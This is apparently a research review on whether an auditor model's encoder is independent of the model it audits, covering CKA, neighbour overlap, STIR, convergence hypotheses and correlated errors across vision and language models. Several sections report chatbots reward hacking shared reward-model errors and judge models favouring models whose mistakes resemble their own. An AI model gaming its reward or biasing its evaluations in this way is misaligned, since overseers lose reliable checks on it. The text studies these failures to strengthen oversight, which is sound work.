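Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and looks only at which inputs are close together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs most similar to input i under the first encoder, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second, then

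overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that every input has the same k neighbours under both encoders.

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can both be high even if the auditor's encoder lacks the feature that matters. Suppose four photographs show a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The target's encoder outputs one number for the ground (+2 for grass, −2 for sand) and one for the animal (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). The auditor's encoder outputs only the number for the ground, so the auditor can't tell a cow from a camel. CKA is still 256 / (√272 × 16), or 0.97. With k = 1, the overlap is 1, because under both encoders each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other animal on the same ground.

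With a larger collection, the overlap score would expose the problem but CKA would not. Suppose there were 11 photographs of each kind and k = 10. For any cow on grass, the target's encoder would place the ten other cows on grass closest. The auditor's encoder would rank those ten cows equally with 11 camels. If ties were broken at random, the overlap would fall to about 0.48, while CKA would still be 0.97.

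### An average over every possible task

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains linear CKA in terms of prediction. A task assigns a number to every photograph, and a linear readout is trained on each of the two representations to predict that number. The two readouts agree on the task to the extent that their predictions go up and down together. Linear CKA is the average of this agreement over many tasks, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

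The average is taken over tasks in which the number assigned to one photograph is uncorrelated with the number assigned to any other. Random labellings are like this, and very few of them resemble a question anyone would ask about animals. An auditor might care about only one task, such as naming the animal, and that task has little effect on the average.

CKA also favours strong features, because its readouts are penalised for large weights and so make little use of weak features. If both encoders represented the ground twice as strongly as the animal, the ground would count 16 times as much. Canonical correlation analysis, another common score, removes this difference in strength. It would score the two encoders in the example at 0.71 instead of 0.97, but it is still an average over tasks.

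Procrustes distance is stricter. It rotates one set of representations onto the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The reverse holds only if the disagreement is limited to a few dimensions.

They also show how to calculate the agreement on the best and worst possible tasks. The worst case is hard to use in an audit, although it sounds ideal for one. When there are many more photographs than features, some labellings are impossible for either encoder to predict, so the lowest agreement is zero or less even for two identical encoders.

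Harvey and colleagues suggest a more promising approach, comparing encoders on a fixed set of tasks. An audit team could test how well each encoder supports predicting the animal, the ground and whether the target's answer is wrong. This measures usable information for linear readouts, one property at a time. It requires some labelled photographs and can't reveal a difference in a property the team didn't test.

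### Testing for shared invariances

A score calculated from a fixed collection of photographs, however large, can't establish invariance. Suppose every camel photograph in the collection has a watermark and no cow photograph does. An encoder that detects only watermarks and one that detects only humps could then produce matching representations for each photograph, giving a CKA of 1. To discover the difference, someone would have to add a watermark to a photograph of a cow. Nanda and colleagues make the same point in causal terms, arguing that observations alone can't settle a claim of invariance because it concerns what happens when someone changes the input.

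Their measure, STIR (similarity through inverted representations), makes those changes. It compares two networks, one of which serves as the reference, in four steps:

1. Take a set of ordinary images.
2. For each image, start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent until the reference network gives the result nearly the same representation as the original.
3. Run the originals and their replacements through the second network.
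4. Calculate the CKA between the second network's representations of the originals and of the replacements, then average over several repetitions.

A high score means that the second network also treats the replacements much like the originals, so it shares the reference network's invariances.

Nanda and colleagues applied this to pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first two pairs below, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors, which teaches the network to ignore such changes. STIR has two values for each pair because either network can be the reference.

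| Pair | CKA | STIR | STIR, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained normally | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both trained adversarially | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The normally trained pair scores slightly higher than the adversarially trained pair on CKA but far lower on STIR, which measures shared invariances. The networks' predictions support the STIR result. On the replacement images, the normally trained networks chose the same category 52% or 35% of the time, depending on which was the reference, while the adversarially trained networks agreed about 90% of the time.

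To test the worst case, Nanda and colleagues searched for replacements that kept the reference network's representation the same while moving the second network's as far as possible. Every score fell below 0.1, even for the adversarial pair, so they did not use this search to compare networks. Two networks with nearly the same invariances on typical replacements can therefore still differ sharply on inputs designed to separate them.

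### Which direction matters for an audit

STIR can reveal two different failures of an audit, depending on which encoder is the reference. When the auditor's encoder is the reference, a low score means that the target responds to changes the auditor misses, such as a watermark that only a fine-tuned target detects. When the target's encoder is the reference, a low score is desirable because it means that the auditor detects differences the target misses, while a high score is a sign that the two may share blind spots.

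In the mixed pair, STIR was 0.405 with the normal network as the reference and 0.509 with the adversarially trained one. CKA can't show this difference because its score is the same whichever network is the reference.

STIR still has CKA's problem with averages because it uses CKA in its last step. In the example with cows and camels, the auditor's encoder ignores the animal, so the replacements could show either animal at random. In a large, balanced collection, the target's representations of the originals and the replacements would still have a CKA of about 0.94. A team would conclude that the target shares the auditor's invariances, even though half the animals had changed.

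Training choices affected the results in ways that CKA might not predict. Networks with different starting weights shared fewer invariances in their later layers than in their early ones, unless they were trained adversarially. ResNets shared more with each other than with VGG networks, an older convolutional design. Nanda and colleagues also compared three training methods meant to make a network ignore the same kind of small pixel change. Most of these comparisons scored only about 0.5, so even networks trained for the same robustness can ignore different things.

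These were small networks trained on images only 32 pixels wide, and the scores may not carry over to CLIP or DINOv2. The replacement images also start as noise and need not resemble any photograph that the target will process in use, so a difference in how two encoders respond to them may never affect an audit. The CLIP-blind pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* are closer to what an auditor needs, because they are real photographs that CLIP represents as similar and DINOv2 does not. But searching for such pairs finds only the differences that occur in the image collection being searched.

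### Do good encoders become alike?

An auditor would gain less from having its own encoder if all good encoders ended up with much the same representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data, or on different kinds of data such as images and text.

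"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. It groups the models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could do well, then measures similarity within each group by nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places. The strongest models were much alike, while the weaker ones varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, on a scale where unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical models 1. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

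They offer three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also work out an idealised case in which a network learns by telling whether two observations occurred close together. Its similarity between observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

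K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If images and text both recorded events without losing any information, networks trained on either would arrive at the same K.

Such convergence would not remove the spurious feature from the cow example. If cows and grass occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, K is log 8, or about 2.1, and both networks will represent them as related. The association accurately summarizes the data. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect biases in their data more faithfully instead of exaggerating them. An auditor and a target could therefore become more accurate as they converge and still share an association that fails for a cow on a beach.

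The hypothesis has two exceptions that matter for audits. Different kinds of data can contain different information, and models built for one narrow purpose may learn their own shortcuts. The second exception could cover many fine-tuned target models.

Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between two models can't establish what either one represents. They borrow an old problem from philosophy, in which horses in poor light trigger the same internal state as dogs. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether that state stands for "dog" or for "dog, or horse in poor light". Similarly, two encoders that respond alike to cows in pastures might both be responding to the pasture. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses a state, which for an audit would mean finding out what the target's head does with it.

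### The dispute over calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence between models comes from how similarity scores are calculated and reported. Two unrelated representations have a CKA score above zero, and the excess grows with the number of features relative to the number of inputs. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so chance alone raises their highest score.

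Their correction starts by shuffling the captions so that each picture has a random one. The researchers recalculate the highest score across all pairs of layers, repeat this many times, and take as a threshold τ the value that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, for example, becomes 0.17.

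Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their nearest neighbours increasingly matched those of the vision models, but the distances between inputs did not. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

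If they are right, an auditor with its own encoder is least independent of the model it audits when it relies on neighbours, as the slice discovery tool MCSD does.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, a paper from October 2026, argues that the calibration can itself remove a trend. When the captions are in random order, the expected CKA for one pair of layers is

√(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions, meaning roughly how many directions the representations spread over. With 1,024 inputs and 200 effective dimensions in each layer, this is about 0.20. Nearest-neighbour overlap has an expected value of k / (n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10, whichever layers are compared.

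The threshold for CKA therefore tends to follow the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that match best. If those dimensions increase quickly enough as models grow, calibration subtracts more from the larger models' scores. The table shows the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA across layers in four families of language models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
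|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia fits the explanation because its raw score rose faster than its threshold. When the researchers compared fixed layers from the middle or end of each network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in each of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

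This evidence also has weaknesses. The experiments included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers normalised the features. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, a different normalisation changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Agreement on neighbours may therefore be less robust than Gröger and colleagues suggest.

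An audit team can avoid part of this dispute. It usually knows which layer the auditor's head receives and, if it has access to the target, which layer the target's head receives. It can then compare those two layers without searching for the best match. It can also use a debiased version of CKA that averages zero for randomly paired inputs. But if the dispute about global convergence is still open, a low calibrated score is not good evidence that two encoders are independent.

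### Broad categories and fine detail

The studies so far compared vision models with language models, but an auditor and its target are often both vision models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of pair in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They first compared DINOv2 with a language model, and found that the overlap between the models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, a car may have the same neighbour in both models because only one other car is available. But in a large collection, its neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while its neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same model of car.

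Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept much more of their overlap under the same test. Pairs such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the two encoders may still choose about half of the same neighbours out of millions of candidates. A team that switches from one to the other may therefore gain less independence than it hopes. The overlap also doesn't show which features cause the disagreement over the remaining neighbours, so some of that disagreement may concern details that are useless for the audit.

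*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the fall to a change of scale. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so comparing them depends on finer distinctions. Overlap between vision models also fell when the researchers increased a collection of everyday photographs from 256 to 16,384. At the median rate they report, a pair of models would lose more than half of its overlap over that increase. Two vision encoders that agree on broad categories may therefore differ on small details, so an auditor might catch an error such as a calf mistaken for a goat.

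Koepke and colleagues also show how CKA can hide such differences in real models. They compared it with representational similarity analysis, which calculates the rank correlation between two encoders' distances for all pairs of inputs. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% as high as between vision models, but the rank correlation was only 51–58% as high. Three directions, which mostly captured broad structure, accounted for 80% of CKA's weight. Two vision models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had a rank correlation of about 0.82. The researchers count them as different families, but they share most of their training method, so encoders with less in common might score lower.

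### Agreeing on neighbours but not on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared CKA with nearest-neighbour overlap. CKA looks at the whole collection of inputs and takes distances into account, while nearest-neighbour overlap looks at small groups and ignores distances. To separate the two changes, the paper adds a score that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. The score counts how many links two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the shortest total length.

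They also made a version of each score that takes distances into account. A shared link between inputs i and j counts in full only if the two models give it the same length, and otherwise has the weight

exp(−|log D_X(i, j) − log D_Y(i, j)| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the distances after rescaling and τ, here unrelated to the calibration threshold, controls the strictness. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with τ = 1 but less than 0.0001 with τ = 0.01.

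Both scores that ignored distances rose with model size after calibration. As the scores required distances to match more closely, agreement weakened and the trend with model size flattened, for both neighbours and the tree. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88% of the links shared between two trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global score mostly repeats the local one.

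An auditor would get only limited protection from measuring different distances between photographs than its target does. The differences could change which photographs fall below a fixed similarity threshold. But an auditor that labels a photograph by a vote among its nearest neighbours would make the same mistakes as a target built the same way if both found the same neighbours, however far away those were.

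### Similar representations where models fail

Convergence may also extend to how models use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) computes, for each word, the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce that word, using categories instead of words for image classifiers. Across vision and language models, a single rotation largely matches one model's directions to the other's. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of part of an image, that model's output named a different object in that part.

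If this holds for an auditor and its target, differences between their encoders may be smaller than they look, since a linear probe can undo a rotation. But the comparison covers only properties that have a name or category, so it doesn't show whether two encoders represent a faint trace of compression or a laboratory's stain similarly.

Models' representations can be most similar on the problems they fail. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They compared the representations of 14 of the models separately on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and easy ones, which at least ten solved. The average CKA was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The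 pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and the gap for common sense was negligible.

Usama and Chang suggest that the models spread their attention more evenly over the text when problems are hard, which makes their representations more alike. They warn that this convergence may reflect shared failures rather than shared truth. If the same happened with image encoders, an auditor would be least independent of its target on hard photographs, where the target most needs checking.

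The CKA values are probably inflated. Each group contained only about 200 problems, far fewer than the number of features in each representation, and the researchers did not apply a calibration like that of Gröger and colleagues. Models with random weights had a higher average CKA than trained models (0.864 compared with 0.612), so much of the similarity must come from the shared transformer architecture rather than from training.

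Pairs of models had more similar representations on problems where their answers differed (average CKA 0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906). The similarity was also mostly limited to the earlier layers. CKA averaged 0.875 before the layer at which a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. Two models can therefore process a problem in much the same way and still make different mistakes, so a team has to compare the auditor's errors with the target's directly to learn whether they fail on the same inputs.

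## What a different architecture, objective or dataset buys

A team can calculate how much a separate encoder helps its auditor by recording which photographs the auditor and the target each get wrong. Most such measurements come from research on ensembles, which are groups of models that vote or average their predictions. An ensemble improves on its members only if they make mistakes on different inputs. Similarly, an auditor that labels photographs can expose a target's mistake only if it does not make the same one.

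### The chance that both models fail

Let p be the share of photographs the target gets wrong, q the share the auditor gets wrong, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both get wrong is

pq + ρ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

The second term is the covariance, which is zero when the errors are unrelated. Suppose the target is wrong on 5% of photographs and the auditor on 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 3.8%, and the auditor repeats about three quarters of the target's mistakes instead of a tenth of them.

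As in the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, a less accurate auditor can be the better choice, even if its errors are partly correlated with the target's. If there are two possible labels, an auditor with a 20% error rate and an error correlation of 0.2 would flag 195 photographs and catch 23 of the target's 50 mistakes. The more accurate auditor would flag 75 and catch 12.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. If every pair in a panel of n models has the same error correlation ρ, their average error varies as much as it would for

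n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of such models is worth more than 1/ρ, or 5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that this figure describes how much independent evidence a panel supplies and doesn't predict how often its majority is right.

### Inputs that are hard for every model

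Models can fail together without sharing any parts. Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programs that such teams might write. They defined θ(x) as the share of that population that fails on input x. For two programs drawn at random, the chance that both fail on a random input X is

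E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term is the chance of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each vision model in some population fails on 10% of photographs overall, but on 55% of the hardest tenth and 5% of the rest. Two such models will both fail on 3.25% of photographs instead of 1%, an error correlation of 0.25, even if their developers never communicated.

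Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods. As Popov and Littlewood explain in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004), each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance of joint failure is

E[θ_A(X)] · E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B. If the hardest tenth of photographs for A did not overlap with the hardest tenth for B, the two models in the example would fail together on only 0.75% of photographs, which is less often than if their failures were independent. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice.

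*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies this theory to neural networks. It lists three conditions under which different design choices should reduce common failures: the choices are logically unrelated, they fail for different reasons, and no option is better than the others overall. Choices about encoders often fail to meet the first condition. For example, a developer who switches from class labels to captions has to change the dataset as well as the objective.

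*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports little experimental evidence that forced differences work, even for ordinary software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested programs written by AI and found 429 cases in which at least two programs failed on the same input. About 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Varying the agent, the model or the programming language did not automatically make the programs behave differently.

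The same algebra shows how much a second encoder can help. Suppose two developers build on one randomly chosen encoder and fine-tune it independently, as in the example of the cow on a beach from Cohen and colleagues. Over a whole collection of photographs, the chance that both models fail is the sum of three parts:

- the chance of joint failure if the failures were unrelated
- the variance of difficulty across photographs
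- the average variance between encoders on the same photograph

Giving the auditor its own encoder removes only the shared failures that come from using the same encoder. Suppose one photograph in ten is hard, and a model has a 95% chance of failing on a hard photograph and a 10% chance on an easy one with half of all possible encoders, but chances of 15% and zero with the other half. Two models will then both fail on about 5.1% of photographs if they share an encoder, and on 3.25% if they have separate ones.

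However, a photograph's difficulty depends on which models are in the population. A photograph that is hard for every network trained on ImageNet may be easy for CLIP. A new dataset or objective might therefore reduce the second part as well, which a new copy of the same kind of encoder cannot do.

### Which differences change a vision model's mistakes

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 vision models to find out which training choices matter most. They paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with other models and counted the ImageNet photographs that exactly one of the two classified correctly. For most comparisons they used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in ability would not affect the count. The number of photographs on which the models differed rose in this order:

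1. a new random start
2. different training settings, such as the learning rate
3. a different architecture
4. a different objective on the same data
5. a different dataset

ResNet-50's most different partner was ALIGN, a Google model trained, much like CLIP, to match web images with text. ResNet-50 alone was right on 76.5% of photographs and ALIGN on 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. This order agrees with the comparison of image-quality scores, where changing the objective gave more protection than changing the architecture.

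The ranking does not isolate the effect of each choice. A new architecture often needs new training settings, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the pairs with the most different errors tended to differ in both objective and dataset. Only two of the 82 models changed the objective alone, compared with 17 for architecture and 12 for dataset. The evidence that the dataset matters more than the objective is therefore weak, but the evidence that the two together matter more than architecture is fairly good.

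Models trained on different data also did well on different categories. CLIP was better than ResNet-50 at human-made objects and worse at animals and other natural subjects. Models that differed only in architecture did not show this split by category. A team auditing a classifier of cows and camels might gain less from CLIP than the overall figures suggest, because CLIP's advantage is mostly in other categories.

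Some of the best partners were much less accurate than the model they helped. Adding ALIGN, which was 75.5% accurate on its own, raised the accuracy of an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet from 80.9% to 84.9%. Adding it to a BiT model trained on JFT, a much larger collection of labelled images, gained only 0.3 points. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that ALIGN helps most when the other model's training data are narrow.

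### The same spurious features in 89 models

Two models can make different mistakes overall and still rely on the same spurious features. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They ranked the photographs in each ImageNet category by how strongly they showed the category's usual spurious features, such as water for otters. To find these features, they selected the five internal features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that contributed most to each category. People then judged whether each one responded to the object or to something else. This process identified at least one spurious feature in 357 of the 1,000 categories.

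The researchers defined a model's spurious gap for a category as its accuracy on the ten photographs with the most spurious features minus its accuracy on the ten with the fewest. All 89 models they tested did worse without the spurious features, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between categories as between models. The correlation between two models' gaps across the 357 categories averaged 0.69, so one model's gaps account for roughly half of the variation in another's.

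Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data affects its biases far more than how it learns. The CLIP models support this conclusion, since they learned from other data and did unusually well on photographs without the spurious features. However, the training recipe also matters, since two versions of ResNet-50 differed by 50 points on peafowl with firemen.

Part of the correlation probably comes from the photographs themselves. Every model was tested on the same 20 photographs in each category, so if the ten otters on land were also small or blurred, every model would do worse on them. Some labels were also misleading. For the category "car wheel", models were 54.2 points less accurate on the photographs that ranked highest for spurious features, because these showed a whole car and the answer "car" counted as wrong. In the five categories where accuracy dropped most, 80% of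 such photographs contained several objects.

An auditor trained on the same data as its target can still be useful. Wang and colleagues found the spurious features with a single ResNet-50, and those features also affected the other 88 models. If the ResNet-50 labelled photographs, it would repeat many of its target's mistakes, but a person who inspects its internal features can learn what the target probably relies on.

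### New weights from the same recipe

The vision comparisons don't separate the effect of shared pretrained weights from that of shared pretraining data, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) does. It studies reward models, which are language models that score a chatbot's answers as human raters would. Developers train chatbots to earn high scores, so a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

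The researchers pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes. The five copies shared an architecture, objective and data source, and differed only in a random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each copy learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

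When choosing the best of 16 new answers, two reward models from different pretrained copies picked different favourites more than half the time. Reward models from the same copy tended to overrate each other's choices, while those from other copies scored the same answers clearly lower. For an audit, this means that fine-tuning the auditor separately still leaves it too favourable to a target with the same starting weights, but a new pretraining run, even with the same recipe, produces an auditor that scores answers noticeably differently.

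The difference also affected results. On a Reddit summarisation task, the researchers measured how often the summary a reward model selected beat one from the original system.

| Who selects the summary | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one pretrained copy | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from five pretrained copies | 90% |

But the five pretrained copies still shared some errors. When a chatbot trained on their average score, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolated in the same wrong way once the answers were far from their training examples.

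The study also includes a small test of what different data can add. The main evaluator was a larger T5 trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. When the researchers instead evaluated the chatbots with PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences, they found more reward hacking. PaLM 2 also differs from T5 in size and pretraining, so the preference data may not be the only reason.

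### Accurate language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face with 349 models and Stanford's Helm with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% of the time on Helm. Random choices would match 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

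They then used a regression to estimate how much each property of a pair contributed. The last row of the table adds up their coefficients for accuracy.

| Property of the pair | Rise in matching wrong answers, Hugging Face | Rise in matching wrong answers, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 points | not estimated |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

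On Helm, a model's accuracy mattered about six times as much as the company that built it. A team that replaces its auditor with an equally capable model from another company might therefore gain little.

A company's name is also an unreliable guide to what is inside a model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models.

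Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore calculate

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The analysis also suggested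 that switching from a transformer to Mamba, a rival architecture, may not be enough to produce different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also showed that similarity between models biases an audit. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on Helm, where judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

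### How much does a different family help?

Developers often release models in families, such as Qwen or Gemini, and choosing an auditor from another family is an easy precaution. Three studies from 2026 disagree about how much it helps. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Study | Models | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | 17 vision-language models | 0.67 | 0.53 |
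| Liu | Models solving reasoning problems | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Frontier models judging answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found the largest effect. It tested 17 models from eight families on about 20,000 questions about photographs. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. If each model is wrong on 20% of questions, one repeats 74% of the other's mistakes when they share a family and 62% when they don't, so a different family helps only modestly.

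Bugaud estimates that the 17 models are equivalent to only 2.86 independent voters. The estimate uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how many separate patterns of error the models have. The formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), for n models with correlation ρ, gives an even lower figure of about 1.7. By that formula, eight models with a correlation of 0.67 would be equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and eight with a correlation of 0.53 to 1.7.

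Correcting for families fixed some wrong answers but introduced others. Five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family and could outvote better answers. On 2.5% of the questions, the best single model was right but the weighted vote of all 17 was wrong. Giving each family one vote corrected 26% of these cases but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, so the overall effect was close to zero. A version that gave more weight to stronger families gained 0.49 points on this benchmark and lost 0.60 on another, which tests reading text in photographs. Qwen2.5-VL is especially good at this, so reducing its influence removed useful answers along with repeated errors.

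*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different companies. Most of the drop came from using different models at all, and choosing them from different companies added little. Using different models still improved accuracy on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, where a vote among four models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 answers from one model.

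Hossain and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using judges from different model families. Their main panel used five open-weight models, each with two prompt styles. Compared with errors by judges from different families, errors by judges from the same family were less correlated by 0.078 on one dataset and more correlated by 0.19 on another. Since the panel included only one model from each family, the same-family judges were presumably the same model with different prompts.

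The studies disagree partly because "family" means something different in each. In Bugaud's study, the Qwen2.5-VL family includes three fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, which probably share their starting weights, and two larger models, which cannot share those weights. The Qwen models in Liu's study share a developer and probably much of their training data, but they differ in size, so they don't share a full set of weights. The same-family pairs among the frontier judges come from three Gemini models whose construction is not public. Models in the same family can therefore share weights, data and architecture to unknown degrees.

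Models from different families can also share an image encoder. Many vision-language models use one from the CLIP or SigLIP line, and Bugaud did not sort the models by encoder. Some of the 0.53 correlation between families may come from shared encoders, so the study can't show what an auditor gains from using a different encoder.

### Difficult questions, wrong labels and shared training

Shared training is only one possible explanation for high correlations between unrelated models. On one dataset, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three accurate judges from different companies. By the formula for panels, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07.

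The researchers tested whether question difficulty explained the correlations among frontier judges. They measured each question's difficulty by how well the open-weight judges did on it, then removed its effect. The average correlation among all six frontier judges hardly changed on this dataset (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second one. This is weak evidence against difficulty as an explanation, because the two groups' errors were nearly unrelated on the first dataset, so the open-weight judges' results could not show which questions were hard for frontier models.

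Wrong labels could also make accurate judges appear to share errors. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and several judges each pick the truly better answer 95% of the time, with independent errors. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, which matches the average for GPT, Claude and Grok. Any two of them would have an error correlation of 0.33, because both would be marked wrong for picking the better answer on mislabeled questions. Their error correlation with an independent judge that is right 67% of the time would be only 0.07.

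Some of the apparent convergence between the best models could therefore come from wrong labels in the test, although this calculation doesn't show that the labels are wrong, and errors at that rate would not account for a correlation of 0.56. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the ten open-weight judges, which were only about 63% accurate and made so many errors of their own that wrong labels could add little to the correlation.

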